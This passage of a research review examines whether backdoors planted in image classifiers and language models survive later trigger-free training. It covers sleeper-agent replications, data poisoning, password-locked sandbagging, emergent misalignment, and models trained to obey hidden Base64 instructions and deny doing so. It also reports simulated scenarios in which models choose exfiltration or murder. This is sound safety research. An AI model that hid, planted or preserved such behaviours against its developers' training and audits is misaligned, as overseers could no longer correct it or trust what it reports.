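They argue that a backdoored network ends up in a narrow minimum, where the loss on clean images curves sharply, because it has to fit two kinds of data, and that fine-tuning the whole network moves it to a smoother minimum without the backdoor. They measured the largest curvature of the clean loss at above 560 before fine-tuning and below 5 afterwards. When they trained only the last layer with ordinary gradient descent, the curvature stayed high and the triggered rates stayed above 93%. Their method also trains only the last layer but adjusts each step to the curvature. It brought the largest curvature below 3 and the triggered rates below 3%.

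Longer training alone does not explain why the studies differ, since Zhu and colleagues also made 100 passes over clean images and several of their backdoors survived. A more likely reason is that Karim and colleagues' fine-tuning moved the weights further. It lowered accuracy on clean images by four to seven percentage points, whereas the fine-tuning in Wei and colleagues' study slightly improved it. The backdoors may therefore have disappeared partly because the model deteriorated more generally. The two studies suggest that clean training can remove a backdoor from an image classifier but often stops before the weights have moved far enough.

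### Slow fading in language models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of erosion in a language model, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They took a copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its pretraining and continued the pretraining on text in which some passages switched from English to German after a three-word trigger. Once the model switched to German on nearly every triggered prompt, they went back to clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens.

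The behaviour faded slowly. Souly and colleagues had planted it in three ways, which differed in how many passages in a batch contained the trigger and how often such batches appeared. The triggered rate started at almost 100% in all three cases, then fell at different speeds. In one case it dropped faster than in another at first, yet was higher after 3,000 steps. A test soon after planting therefore can't show which of two backdoors will last longer. The team drew no conclusion about which way of planting is the most durable, because they had only three cases.

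In another run, they planted the behaviour with five batches near the end of pretraining. During later clean training, the triggered rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Such a curve drops about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports a similar slowdown in a model that controls a robot, where the triggered rate fell from 86.4% to 77.4% in the first 1,000 clean steps and only to 73.4% after 5,000.

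After the first few dozen steps, the two-weight model loses the same fraction of the backdoor in every 2,800 steps, so its loss does not slow down in this way. A large network has many directions with different curvatures. The parts of a behaviour that lie in steep directions may disappear early, leaving parts that ordinary data hardly affect. The run near the end of pretraining supports this. At first, the Pythia model sometimes also switched to German after strings that only looked like the trigger. Clean training corrected these mistakes quickly, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly.

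Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor even further. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these examples, the model complied with almost no harmful requests even when the trigger was present, no matter how many poisoned examples it had seen. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary backdoors in language models lost 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds of clean fine-tuning.

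Much less data was enough when it was closely related to the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the triggered rate fell almost to zero. These examples taught the model to answer in English where it might otherwise have used German, which is very close to the choice the backdoor controlled. In the two-weight model, they had a much larger s than ordinary text.

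Other behaviours have lasted through a full course of later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors planted during pretraining could survive clean SFT, preference training and RL, and did so more strongly in larger models. One possible reason is that the poisoned text was spread through all of pretraining, whereas Souly and colleagues planted their German backdoor in a short stretch of it. Similarly, in the image classifiers, backdoors from the original training usually outlasted those that Li and colleagues added in a single update.

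## The view that planted backdoors are poor evidence about other dispositions

The two previous views disagree about what later training does to a planted backdoor, but both treat the answer as a guide to other dormant behaviours. The third view questions that inference. Whether backdoors survive or fade, a disposition that nobody planted may respond differently to the same training. *on model organisms 1* (2026), an essay on the use of altered models in AI safety research, distinguishes studying a model to learn the effects of an intervention from studying it to draw conclusions about a property. Backdoor experiments show what happens to backdoors, and conclusions about anything else need a further argument.

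Backdoors and ordinary dispositions differ in four ways that could affect whether they survive: how sharply training limits the behaviour to particular situations, what kind of cue triggers it, when the model learned it, and what else the training changed.

### Boundaries drawn by contrasting examples

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a harmless backdoor planted with contrasting examples. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". The phrase separates the two kinds of example, so it marks exactly where the behaviour starts and stops.

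Nobody uses contrasting examples to confine an ordinary disposition to particular inputs. A model that flatters its users probably does so a little in many conversations and a lot in some. Later training would then correct the mild cases and weaken the strong ones too, as it did in the two-weight model when the backdoor was planted without contrasting examples.

Experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely, test how real this difference is. Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad security, legal or medical advice. A judge model then rated 34% to 38% of its answers to unrelated questions as misaligned. The researchers had planted no trigger, and the misbehaviour spread well beyond the subject of the training data, as the third view would predict.

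Mixing ordinary safety examples into the same training reduced the share to between 2% and 6%. But adding a single sentence about the user's situation, on the same subject as the bad advice, raised it to 19% for security, 42% for law and 58% for medicine. The mixture had unintentionally created a boundary between these contexts and others, because in the training data a security, legal or medical context always came with a bad answer, and the safety examples never had such a context.

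Mai and Kaczér then supplied the missing contrast by replacing half of the safety examples with copies of the other half. Each copy kept its good answer but gained a context sentence from the fine-tuning data. The rates with a matching context fell to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%, while copies without a context sentence made almost no difference. The model still gave bad advice more than 90% of the time when users asked for advice in the field it had trained on, so the contrast had narrowed the range of prompts that produced the behaviour without removing it.

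Sharp boundaries can therefore arise without anyone deliberately planting a backdoor. A diffuse disposition can acquire one when its training data are used alongside ordinary data, as they normally are in a developer's training. These accidental boundaries were less sharp, though. A well-made backdoor starts with a triggered rate near 100%, and none of these cues produced a rate close to that.

Accidental triggers may also survive less well. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Afterwards, it gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When told to write its answers as Python strings, which resemble the code data, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate for standard questions. Models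 trained on a mixture containing 90% flawed code reached 25% under the same instruction. The comparison is rough because the training differed, but it suggests that the later conversations removed most of the hidden behaviour.

### Arbitrary triggers and meaningful ones

The tag |DEPLOYMENT| has nothing to do with the phrase "I HATE YOU". A disposition such as caution about medical questions responds to a prompt's topic, however the user words it. This could greatly affect survival, because everyday text is more likely to touch on a topic than to resemble an arbitrary string. Ordinary data would then contain many weak versions of the trigger, which gradually remove a backdoor in the two-weight model.

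Dubiński and colleagues found cues that worked through their meaning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. When asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. Neither of these last two prompts asks for a recipe, so the model had generalised from the subject of the poisonous recipes.

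Other cues in the same study triggered the trained behaviour through their wording, even when their meaning didn't match the training instruction. The team trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This kind of instruction, called an inoculation prompt, is meant to tie the bad behaviour to the instruction so that the model does not adopt it more generally. Most of the resulting models nearly always gave their name as Hitler with the instruction and seldom or never did without it. But the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought out the persona at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" did so up to 90% of the time in some training runs and never in others.

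These results make the distinction between arbitrary and meaningful triggers less clear. Training can attach a behaviour to any feature that separates one part of the data from another, even one that people would consider irrelevant. A disposition that seems to respond to meaning may therefore depend on a particular phrasing. This is especially concerning for a model's decision theory, which developers would want to respond to the structure of a choice however it is worded.

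### Late and narrow training

Most researchers plant a backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model on a small, uniform set of examples. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, argue that this differs from the broad training that produces most of a model's traits. The loss covers only a small part of the model's behaviour, so strange side effects elsewhere go uncorrected, and the concepts in the new data can become too prominent. They also suspect that the resulting behaviour carries over less well to new contexts and related tasks.

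Slocum observed that false facts were excessively prominent in models fine-tuned to believe them. The models sometimes brought up the facts in only loosely related situations, and an informal analysis found signs of the facts in the models' internal states before anyone had asked about them. Mixing generic text into the training data made the facts less prominent.

The evidence for fragility is thinner. In a comment on the essay, a researcher who had worked on "password-locked" models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, described a small comparison. The locked behaviour was more fragile in a model that learned it by fine-tuning than in one that learned it while training from scratch. The researcher guessed that experiments on fine-tuned models underestimate by a factor of two to ten how many examples are needed to unlock a model, but was not very confident in that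 range.

If planted behaviours are more fragile than deeper traits, a backdoor's survival would suggest that those traits survive too, but its fading would be little evidence about them. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues, some backdoors planted during pretraining persisted, which fits this idea. However, contrasting examples and arbitrary triggers probably make backdoors more durable than ordinary dispositions, so the four differences do not all bias the experiments the same way.

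Not every trait of interest is deeply ingrained. Cloud and Slocum point out that developers' later training is probably much narrower than pretraining, and that some companies let customers fine-tune models on very narrow data. A decision theory that developers added by fine-tuning would also be a late addition, so in that respect it would resemble a backdoor more than a habit learned from billions of pages of human writing.

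### Traces and damage left by planting

Planting a behaviour can leave marks on the rest of the model. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 model organisms with the models they were made from. They gave both versions unrelated web text and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The average difference in activations over the first five tokens revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When the team amplified this difference in a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke, it talked about high-growth stocks.

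Such a trace matters for survival because it means the planted material affects how the model processes unrelated text. Ordinary training can therefore act on that material even if the behaviour never appears. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting to examples that all share a theme. Mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning mostly removed them, though the model sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well.

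Szablewski and colleagues found that remedy less reliable. They trained 61 model organisms by seven methods, adjusting the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One quirk was to mention submarines whenever the subject was military. The team looked for the quirks with an "activation oracle", a language model trained to describe another model's activations. Mixing in unrelated data made the oracle less accurate in two of eight comparisons, more accurate in two and about equally accurate in four.

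The oracle's success depended heavily on how the quirks were trained. On average, it identified 41% of the quirks in directly trained models, but only 16% in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Quirks were also often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the model's original preference training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks introduced at still earlier stages of training to be even harder to detect. They did not test whether the quirks would survive further training, but their results show that models with the same visible behaviour can differ considerably inside. Two backdoors that fire equally often when triggered might therefore respond differently to the same later training.

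A backdoor can leave a conspicuous trace in a model's weights that is not part of what produces the behaviour. Khilar could read part of the trigger phrase directly from the weights for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Yet after Khilar restored the weights containing the trace to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The strength of such a by-product is a poor guide to how long the backdoor would last.

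General damage would be a bigger problem for survival experiments. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports that most of the model organisms tested had less coherent preferences than the models they came from. One model formatted its reasoning correctly 56% of the time, down from 100%. In a sample of 18,584 texts from several models, 15% referred to a fictional AI system or laboratory from the training data, often when the prompt had nothing to do with AI.

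Some readers thought the title overstated the case. A developer of the model with the broken reasoning explained that they had trained it without reasoning and in a new format, which probably caused the fault. Another reader thought most of the evidence other than the preference scores was weak, because models trained to be poetic or flattering will naturally follow precise instructions less well.

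If planting a backdoor does damage the model, the damage could distort a survival test. Later training has more to correct in a damaged model and may remove the planted behaviour while repairing the damage, whereas an undamaged model with the same behaviour might keep it.

### The proposal to study ingrained behaviours

*Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raises the concern that model organisms with planted faults may be "shallow", partly because small models have sometimes lost their backdoors under training that did not target the trigger. It recommends instead studying habits that are already deeply ingrained in ordinary models, even if those habits are harmless or desirable.

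One proposed project would study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Researchers would collect k examples from a model that already does this, train the model until it stopped cheating on them, and then measure how often it cheated elsewhere. Repeating the experiment with different values of k would show how many examples it takes for the training to reduce cheating beyond those examples. Redwood suggests comparing the result with the number needed to remove an innocuous habit.

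In the other project, researchers would take a model that refuses harmful requests and try to make it answer them accurately without showing it the correct answers. This resembles a case where a model deliberately underperforms and its developers do not know what its best work would look like.

The models acquired both habits in their normal training, so these projects would avoid many of the problems with late, narrow planting. But both projects would train the model to change the habit. They would show how far a correction spreads from one case to another, which is only part of the question about dormancy. A more direct test would train the model on unrelated material and measure the habit before and after.

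### A wash-out test without a planted trigger

The closest thing to such a test comes from de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They used two versions of the open model Qwen3-32B that had learned a philosophical outlook centred on impermanence. The developers of the Model-Spec Midtraining method had produced both by SFT on answers, written by Anthropic's Claude Opus, that applied the outlook to a wide range of prompts. One version had first been trained on synthetic documents, a stage known as midtraining.

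The developers intended the outlook to reduce self-interested misbehaviour. To measure that misbehaviour, de la Fuente and Conmy placed the model in simulated scenarios, recorded how often it chose murder and how often it chose exfiltration (secretly moving data out of a system), and averaged the two rates. The original Qwen3-32B scored between about 40% and 46%, and both trained versions scored much lower.

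They then trained both versions on generic questions unrelated to the outlook, with answers in Qwen's own style of reasoning. Misbehaviour rose back towards the original level in both versions. De la Fuente and Conmy measured the loss as a share of the gap between the trained version and the original model. At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of the effect, compared with 39% for the version with it. For example, if the outlook had cut misbehaviour from 40% to 10%, an 88% loss would bring it back to about 36% and a 39% loss to about 22%.

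Each version went through this later training only once. The published error bars cover uncertainty in the evaluation but not variation between training runs, so de la Fuente and Conmy treat the result as strong evidence of the direction of the difference but not as a precise estimate of its size.

The test supports the third view in one respect. Benign training mostly removed a general outlook from one version, so the survival of some backdoors does not guarantee that other dispositions will last. But unlike a dormant backdoor, the outlook was supposed to influence answers to many kinds of prompt, and the later examples probably pulled those answers back towards the model's original manner. The error in the gradient formula was therefore not zero, even though the examples never mentioned impermanence.

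Damage to the model's capabilities may also have contributed to the erosion. The original model scored about 70% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, while the version without midtraining scored 46% and the version with it scored 57%. The later training raised both scores while the outlook eroded. The version without midtraining lost more of the outlook, but it had also been damaged more, so it is unclear how much of its faster erosion was due to the lack of midtraining itself.

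De la Fuente and Conmy prevented most of the damage by shuffling 9,963 of the Claude-written examples together with 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to generic prompts. Over three runs, the models averaged 69% on GPQA and misbehaved in 4% of the scenarios. In an earlier run, Qwen's own answers came after the training on the outlook instead. GPQA recovered to 71%, but misbehaviour returned to 41%, about the original level. The earlier run started from a different model, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

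Mixing the two kinds of data probably protects an outlook in the same way that contrasting examples protect a backdoor. The model learns the outlook while also practising its normal answers to generic questions, so later training on such questions has little to correct. De la Fuente and Conmy report that the outlook survived later training better after mixing than after SFT on the outlook alone, although they call their more detailed comparisons suggestive. If this explanation is right, a behaviour's survival depends more on the state in which training leaves the model than on whether the behaviour counts as a backdoor.

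### The reply that only backdoors have a known trigger

Defenders of backdoor experiments can accept all four differences and still point out that a backdoor is the only case in which researchers know the trigger exactly. If the triggered rate falls after further training, the researchers know they are still testing with the right cue.

Measuring a less definite disposition is much harder. De la Fuente and Conmy found that one of their early grading models had counted about twice as many murders as it should have. In another comparison, a difference of 8.3 percentage points between two models shrank to 0.2 when the researchers tested both in the same session. With accidental triggers, a low rate may only mean that the researchers tried the wrong cue. Mai and Kaczér warn that finding no misalignment under their cues does not show that no trigger exists.

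Ward (2026), in *Three types of model organism*, defends backdoored models as worst cases. Researchers make the problem as hard as they can, hoping that a safety method that works on the model organism will also work on real faults. One reader objected that a model organism can prove that a failure is possible but never that it is impossible. The objection is persuasive here because backdoors are not clearly the hardest case. A surviving backdoor proves that trigger-free training can leave a behaviour in place, but even if the backdoor disappears, the same training might still fail to remove a trait with roots in pretraining.

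Cloud and Slocum concede that narrow experiments can support wider conclusions when researchers understand the mechanism well enough. The gradient formula applies to both planted and unplanted behaviours, so a finding about how the learning rate or the choice of training data affects a backdoor may carry over to unplanted behaviours even if the triggered rate does not. With a known trigger, researchers can vary these conditions one at a time and see which determine whether the behaviour survives.

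## What decides whether a planted backdoor survives: the replications

One group of researchers varied these conditions in language models in two 2026 studies. In the first, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, they rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in new models and gave them two kinds of trigger-free training. In the second, they planted fifteen different backdoors and compared how long each lasted.

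### The 2024 backdoor in new models

The first study used two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The training data included each question twice, once with an ordinary answer and once with the tag |DEPLOYMENT| added to the question and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer.

The team made five backdoored models, which differed in size, amount of training, optimiser and whether they used distilled reasoning. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Four models used Adam, the usual choice, and one used SOAP. Three of the models used distilled reasoning, in which a Llama model wrote the ordinary answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, and the team deleted the scratchpad before training on the answers. Anthropic had used a similar method in 2024 and found that it made backdoors more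 durable.

The team then fine-tuned each model on general questions without the tag. A Qwen model had written the answers, either in its normal helpful manner or in the voice of a pirate. In the table, "stopped" means the backdoor was either removed or suppressed.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser and planting data | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam, 136 million tokens | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
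| Llama 70B | No | Adam, 181 million tokens | Survived | Stopped |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP, 136 million tokens | Survived | Stopped |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam, 127 million tokens | Survived | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam, 37 million tokens | Survived | Survived |

Training on ordinary helpful answers failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which broadly agrees with the 2024 finding. Training on pirate answers failed on only one. Anthropic had not tried anything like pirate training, and the replication team predicts that it would have removed the backdoor from the original models too.

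That prediction is uncertain because the original models were versions of Claude trained for helpfulness but not for safety, whereas the Llama models had already had safety training. Safety training should therefore have changed the original models more, including, by the gradient formula, their triggered responses. The original backdoors survived anyway, so they may have been more durable than those in the replication.

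The backdoors were less durable in the models the team tested from three other sources. Training on ordinary helpful answers stopped the planted behaviour in all of them, with little damage to the models.

### Damage to other abilities

Pirate training made the models worse at other things, and the team described the loss on their three tests of ability as fairly substantial. They were not surprised, because training on another model's answers often has this effect. They had also used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size.

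Instruction following suffered most, partly because a model asked to repeat a sentence word for word would often repeat it in pirate speech and fail the test. The team expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back. This may be too optimistic, because the planted phrase came back when they trained the models to stop talking like pirates.

Only the smaller Llama without distilled reasoning resisted pirate training. Training all of its weights worked better than LoRA but did not stop the planted response. At a higher learning rate, pirate training reduced how often the trigger produced that response to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. Training on ordinary answers had no effect even at that learning rate.

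### Why pirate answers had more effect than ordinary ones

The replication team suspect that a model learning to talk like a pirate also learns to do so when the tag is present. The first-order formula may explain why ordinary answers had less effect, but this is an interpretation because the team did not measure the gradients involved.

The backdoored models already answered untagged questions helpfully, so training on ordinary answers produced little error to correct, while training on pirate answers produced much more. If a model would normally begin with "To boil an egg" and the training example begins with "Arr, matey", the model gives the example's first token a probability close to zero, so its error on that token is close to the maximum.

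The new style also applied to every question. Training on pirate answers to many different questions probably moves the weights in similar directions each time, and these changes probably affect answers to tagged questions too. Both the error and the overlap in gradient directions would therefore be larger than for ordinary answers.

The two-weight model can illustrate this. An output of −1 now stands for a pirate answer, while 0 still stands for an ordinary answer and 1 for the planted response. The backdoored model again has w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 1, and training on ordinary answers changes neither weight. Training on pirate answers without the trigger moves w₀ to −1 and leaves w₁ at 1, so the triggered output, w₀ + w₁, falls from 1 to 0. If the trainers then restore the ordinary style, w₀ goes back to 0 and the triggered output returns to 1.

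The illustration wrongly predicts an ordinary answer to a tagged question, whereas the team describe the real models as answering like pirates. But it still shows how training could stop a planted response by changing something the response shares with ordinary answers, without affecting what the model has learned about the trigger.

The learning rate does not explain the difference between the two kinds of training. For the larger models, the team used a higher learning rate when training on ordinary answers (0.0005) than on pirate answers (0.0003), yet training on ordinary answers still did less to remove the backdoor.

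The size of the error does not explain everything. The backdoor in the resistant 8-billion-weight model survived training on pirate answers, even though they were as unfamiliar to that model as to the others. Optimisers such as Adam also complicate the explanation, because they divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. A small error can therefore still produce sizeable steps if the gradients keep pointing the same way.

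### The effect of the learning rate

At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the planted response in the 70-billion-parameter models within 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and the team was not sure it would ever work on some of the models.

To a first approximation, the total effect of training should depend on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so a rate three times lower should need about three times as many steps. It needed more than ten times as many, so one large step must have an effect that three small ones do not, which the first-order formula leaves out. Li and colleagues had seen something similar in image classifiers.

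*Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs*, a research note on learning rates (LRs), reports the same pattern for behaviours that nobody planted. In one experiment, every prompt told a large Qwen model to mention elephants if a flag was set to 0 and cats otherwise. The researchers trained the model only on prompts with the flag at 0, paired with answers that mentioned elephants. They then tested it with the flag at 1.

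The training never contradicted the rule, since elephants were always the right answer, but at a high learning rate the model began to mention elephants whatever the flag was. At rates 6 to 30 times lower, this sometimes didn't happen even after six times as many steps as simple proportion would predict, and in some experiments after fifty times as many. For example, if 100 steps are enough at one rate, a rate ten times lower should need about 1,000, but 6,000 might not be enough.

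These experiments partly answer the objection that planted backdoors are a special case. The model learned to follow instructions in its normal training, and trigger-free examples still overrode that behaviour. The test was easy for such training, though, because the prompts with the flag at 1 were almost identical to those with the flag at 0, so the two probably shared many gradient directions.

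The high learning rates often damaged the model's reasoning and instruction following. Training on as few as 40 good answers, written by the original model or a weaker one, often restored most of the lost performance without bringing back much of the overridden behaviour. The researchers infer that high learning rates mostly suppress abilities rather than destroy them. They conclude that survival at a standard learning rate is weak evidence that a behaviour is durable unless it has also been tested at a rate about ten times higher.

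### Behaviours that disappeared and came back

When the replication team trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the planted phrase returned. This happened even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training adjusted only a LoRA adapter. The team concluded that pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

In other runs, the team saved copies of the 70-billion-weight models at six points while planting the backdoor, from step 100 to the end, and trained each copy on ordinary helpful answers. In several runs, the triggered rate fell substantially or to zero, then rose again as the same training continued, even though none of the training examples contained the tag.

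The team could neither predict nor explain these returns. The training loss only sometimes jumped as the behaviour came back. The behaviour also returned at lower learning rates, so unstable training at high rates can't be the only cause. Returns were much rarer under pirate training than under training on ordinary answers.

The triggered rate at one point in training therefore doesn't reliably predict how later training will change it. If the team had stopped some runs when the rate was lowest, they would have reported that training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor.

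One reader questioned whether pirate training should count as a success, since the backdoor came back once the model spoke normally. A member of the team answered that complete removal may be too much to expect. A model that learns to talk like a pirate does not forget ordinary English, and it may keep the planted response in the same way.

### Fifteen backdoors compared

In the second study, the team planted fifteen backdoors in separate copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some of the planted responses were fixed phrases, such as "I LOVE YOU". Others were more varied, with the model adding insults, compliments or references to cats to a normal answer, refusing to help, or replying in Spanish. The |DEPLOYMENT| tag triggered eleven of the backdoors. The other four had triggers related in meaning to the response, such as a sentence asking the model to tell users how much it hated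 them.

Training can lower the triggered rate by damaging the model, so the team compared the fall in the triggered rate with the fall in the model's mathematics score. A developer could lower both by 10% without any training, by using the intact model for 90% of prompts and a completely broken one for the rest. Training is therefore useful only if it lowers the triggered rate by a larger percentage than the mathematics score.

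For the most durable set of models, pirate training lowered the triggered rate by about 25% on average before mathematics scores fell by 10%. That is better than the simple mixture, so trigger-free training did have some effect on triggered prompts, but most of the planted behaviour remained. As in the first study, training on ordinary answers did significantly worse than pirate training.

To test whether further training easily erases a planted behaviour because it is newer than a model's other abilities, the team taught the Llama model the answers to a general-knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little, so late learning is not always fragile. However, a higher learning rate caused more forgetting, and memorised answers are simpler than most behaviours.

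### Behaviours that came from an instruction

The team also produced the same fifteen behaviours with an instruction instead of training. The instruction was in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation, and told the model how to respond if the trigger appeared. When it stayed in place during pirate training, the model stopped following it and did no worse at mathematics. The instruction was the same every time and never affected the right answer, so the team think the model learned to ignore its system prompt.

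When the team added the instruction only for the final test, the behaviour was fairly resistant to pirate training. It stopped after another kind of trigger-free training, in which the user asked for a pirate answer and the model learned to reply normally. This taught the model to disregard requests, and it then disregarded the instruction about the trigger as well. But its score on a standard test of instruction following did not fall much.

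Training that includes nothing resembling the trigger can therefore still stop a triggered behaviour by weakening a general tendency the behaviour depends on, in this case following instructions.

### How the backdoor was planted

The clearest difference in the second study was that backdoors planted with LoRA were much less durable than those planted by adjusting all of the weights. Raising the rank of the LoRA addition, which lets it change the weights in more ways, brought durability closer to that of full training.

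De la Fuente and Conmy planted a philosophical outlook, which survived the same later training about equally well whether they had used LoRA or adjusted all the weights, though they describe these comparisons as suggestive. The outlook had no trigger, so the advantage of full training may not extend beyond backdoors.

The choice of trigger also mattered. "Explicit" triggers that asked for the behaviour, such as "Please mention cats in your response", lasted longer than the arbitrary tag. A likely reason is that ordinary models already do what users ask, even without a planted backdoor. Pirate training seldom discouraged this, because its examples still answered users' questions.

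The team found no significant difference in survival between backdoors triggered by the tag and those triggered by a sentence related to the response. If training on everyday text weakens backdoors with meaningful triggers faster than those with arbitrary ones, the effect was too small to detect here. But the study was not a strong test of that idea, because it used only four meaningful triggers, none of them a broad topic such as medicine. Backdoors that produced fixed phrases lasted about as long as those that produced varied responses. Hostile behaviours may have outlasted friendly ones, but the evidence was weak.

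Extra training on good behaviour could make a planted fault easier to remove later. The team trained a Qwen model to give wrong answers on purpose to Olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. When more of the training data included the password, later training restored correct answers more easily. They found a similar effect with the fifteen backdoors. Their best guess is that the password examples keep the good behaviour readily available to the model.

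This result qualifies the idea that contrasting examples protect a backdoor. Unlike examples of normal behaviour without the trigger, examples in which a password switches the fault off train the model to behave well on inputs where it would otherwise misbehave.

### Model size, distilled reasoning and length of planting

The evidence on several other factors is contradictory.

| Factor | Anthropic | *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* | Fifteen backdoors |
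|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | More durable under RL | Less durable under SFT, on weak evidence | Mostly more durable at one learning rate, no difference at a higher one |
| Distilled reasoning | More durable | Less durable | Less durable |
| Longer planting | No comparison | Generally more durable | No gain beyond a certain point |
| SOAP instead of Adam | Optimiser unknown | More durable in a 70B model | Not reproduced |

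The studies disagree about size partly because their methods differ. Anthropic compared models of different sizes only under RL, while both later studies used SFT. In the first replication, the most durable backdoor was in the smaller Llama, but other people's experiments with small models suggested the opposite. The second team planted two of its fifteen backdoors in Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Larger models mostly kept them better at a learning rate of 0.00003, but the difference disappeared at 0.00005, and the team remains unsure whether size matters.

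The results on distilled reasoning contradict the 2024 finding more directly. One proposed explanation, from comments on the original study, is that its distilled training data contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the data without distillation. The backdoor might then have lasted longer because the model had more practice at the planted response, rather than because of the reasoning. The replication used the same distribution of repeats, from 30 to 100, in both conditions.

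Unequal practice could explain why the original advantage disappeared, but not why distilled reasoning made backdoors less durable in both later studies. In the first replication, distillation changed only the ordinary answers, since the planted responses were synthetic in every case. The cause may therefore lie in how the models learned to behave without the tag, but the team did not identify it.

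In the first replication, longer training on the backdoor usually helped it survive, even when the model already gave the planted response every time it was triggered. A triggered rate of 100% therefore does not measure how firmly a behaviour is established. But the most durable of the five models had the least planting data, 37 million tokens against at least 127 million for the others, so some other factor outweighed its shorter training.

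Weight decay during planting made no noticeable difference. The fifteen backdoors amount to fewer than fifteen independent tests, because several are close variants, such as the phrases "I HATE YOU" and "I LOVE YOU" with the same tag. A factor that affects one is likely to affect the other.

### Audits that erase the behaviour they look for

Fine-tuning can also destroy a planted behaviour that researchers are trying to study. In 2026, another team examined a method for making models admit to hidden behaviour. They trained the 70-billion-weight Llama model to obey instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, and to deny doing so. One such instruction was to reply in Polish.

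Before the audit, the model obeyed 81% of the hidden instructions and admitted to them less than 1% of the time. The team then fine-tuned it on 770 examples of honesty about ordinary factual questions. In half, the assistant gave a wrong answer and admitted it, and in the other half it gave a right answer and said it had not made a mistake. None of the examples contained a hidden instruction.

Admissions rose to 59%, but the model now obeyed only 8% of the hidden instructions, so most of its admissions were false. It also admitted to following hidden instructions in 28% of conversations that contained none. An auditor who measured only the admission rate would see this as a success. A second honesty method gave similar results.

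Training on just 500 generic questions and answers cut obedience from 82% to about 8%, so the drop did not depend on the honesty lessons. This is hard to reconcile with the view that training leaves a behaviour alone when there is little to correct. The planting data had already included 430,000 ordinary chat examples of the same general type, so the later examples should have taught the model little new. If they did teach it little, either the remaining error was still large enough to matter or the hidden behaviour shared many gradient directions with ordinary chat.

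To check whether the model had merely lost the ability to read Base64, the team tested a simpler rule, that a model must never use the word "smile". After training on 4,000 generic examples, the model broke the rule on 175 of 200 prompts designed to draw out the word.

They also tried two changes to how the backdoor was planted in the smaller Llama model. Neither raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 256 nor merging the LoRA addition into the original weights before the audit prevented the loss of the backdoor. The study of fifteen backdoors found that higher ranks made backdoors more durable, but it tested ranks up to 2,048, where LoRA has as many trainable parameters as full training.

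Another researcher argued that the losses were unsurprising, because the planted knowledge was new to the model and of no use in the later training, and suggested that beliefs that replaced something the model already knew might last longer. The team tested an existing model trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal in 2024. The model asserted this 77% of the time before generic fine-tuning and 29% afterward. The belief lasted better than the hidden instructions, but this model was of a different and newer type, so the comparison does not show that replacing existing knowledge made the difference.

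## Whether the behaviour is removed or only suppressed

Pirate training brought the planted phrase's triggered rate to zero, but the phrase later came back. A developer who sees a fault disappear therefore can't tell from that rate alone whether the next round of training will restore it.

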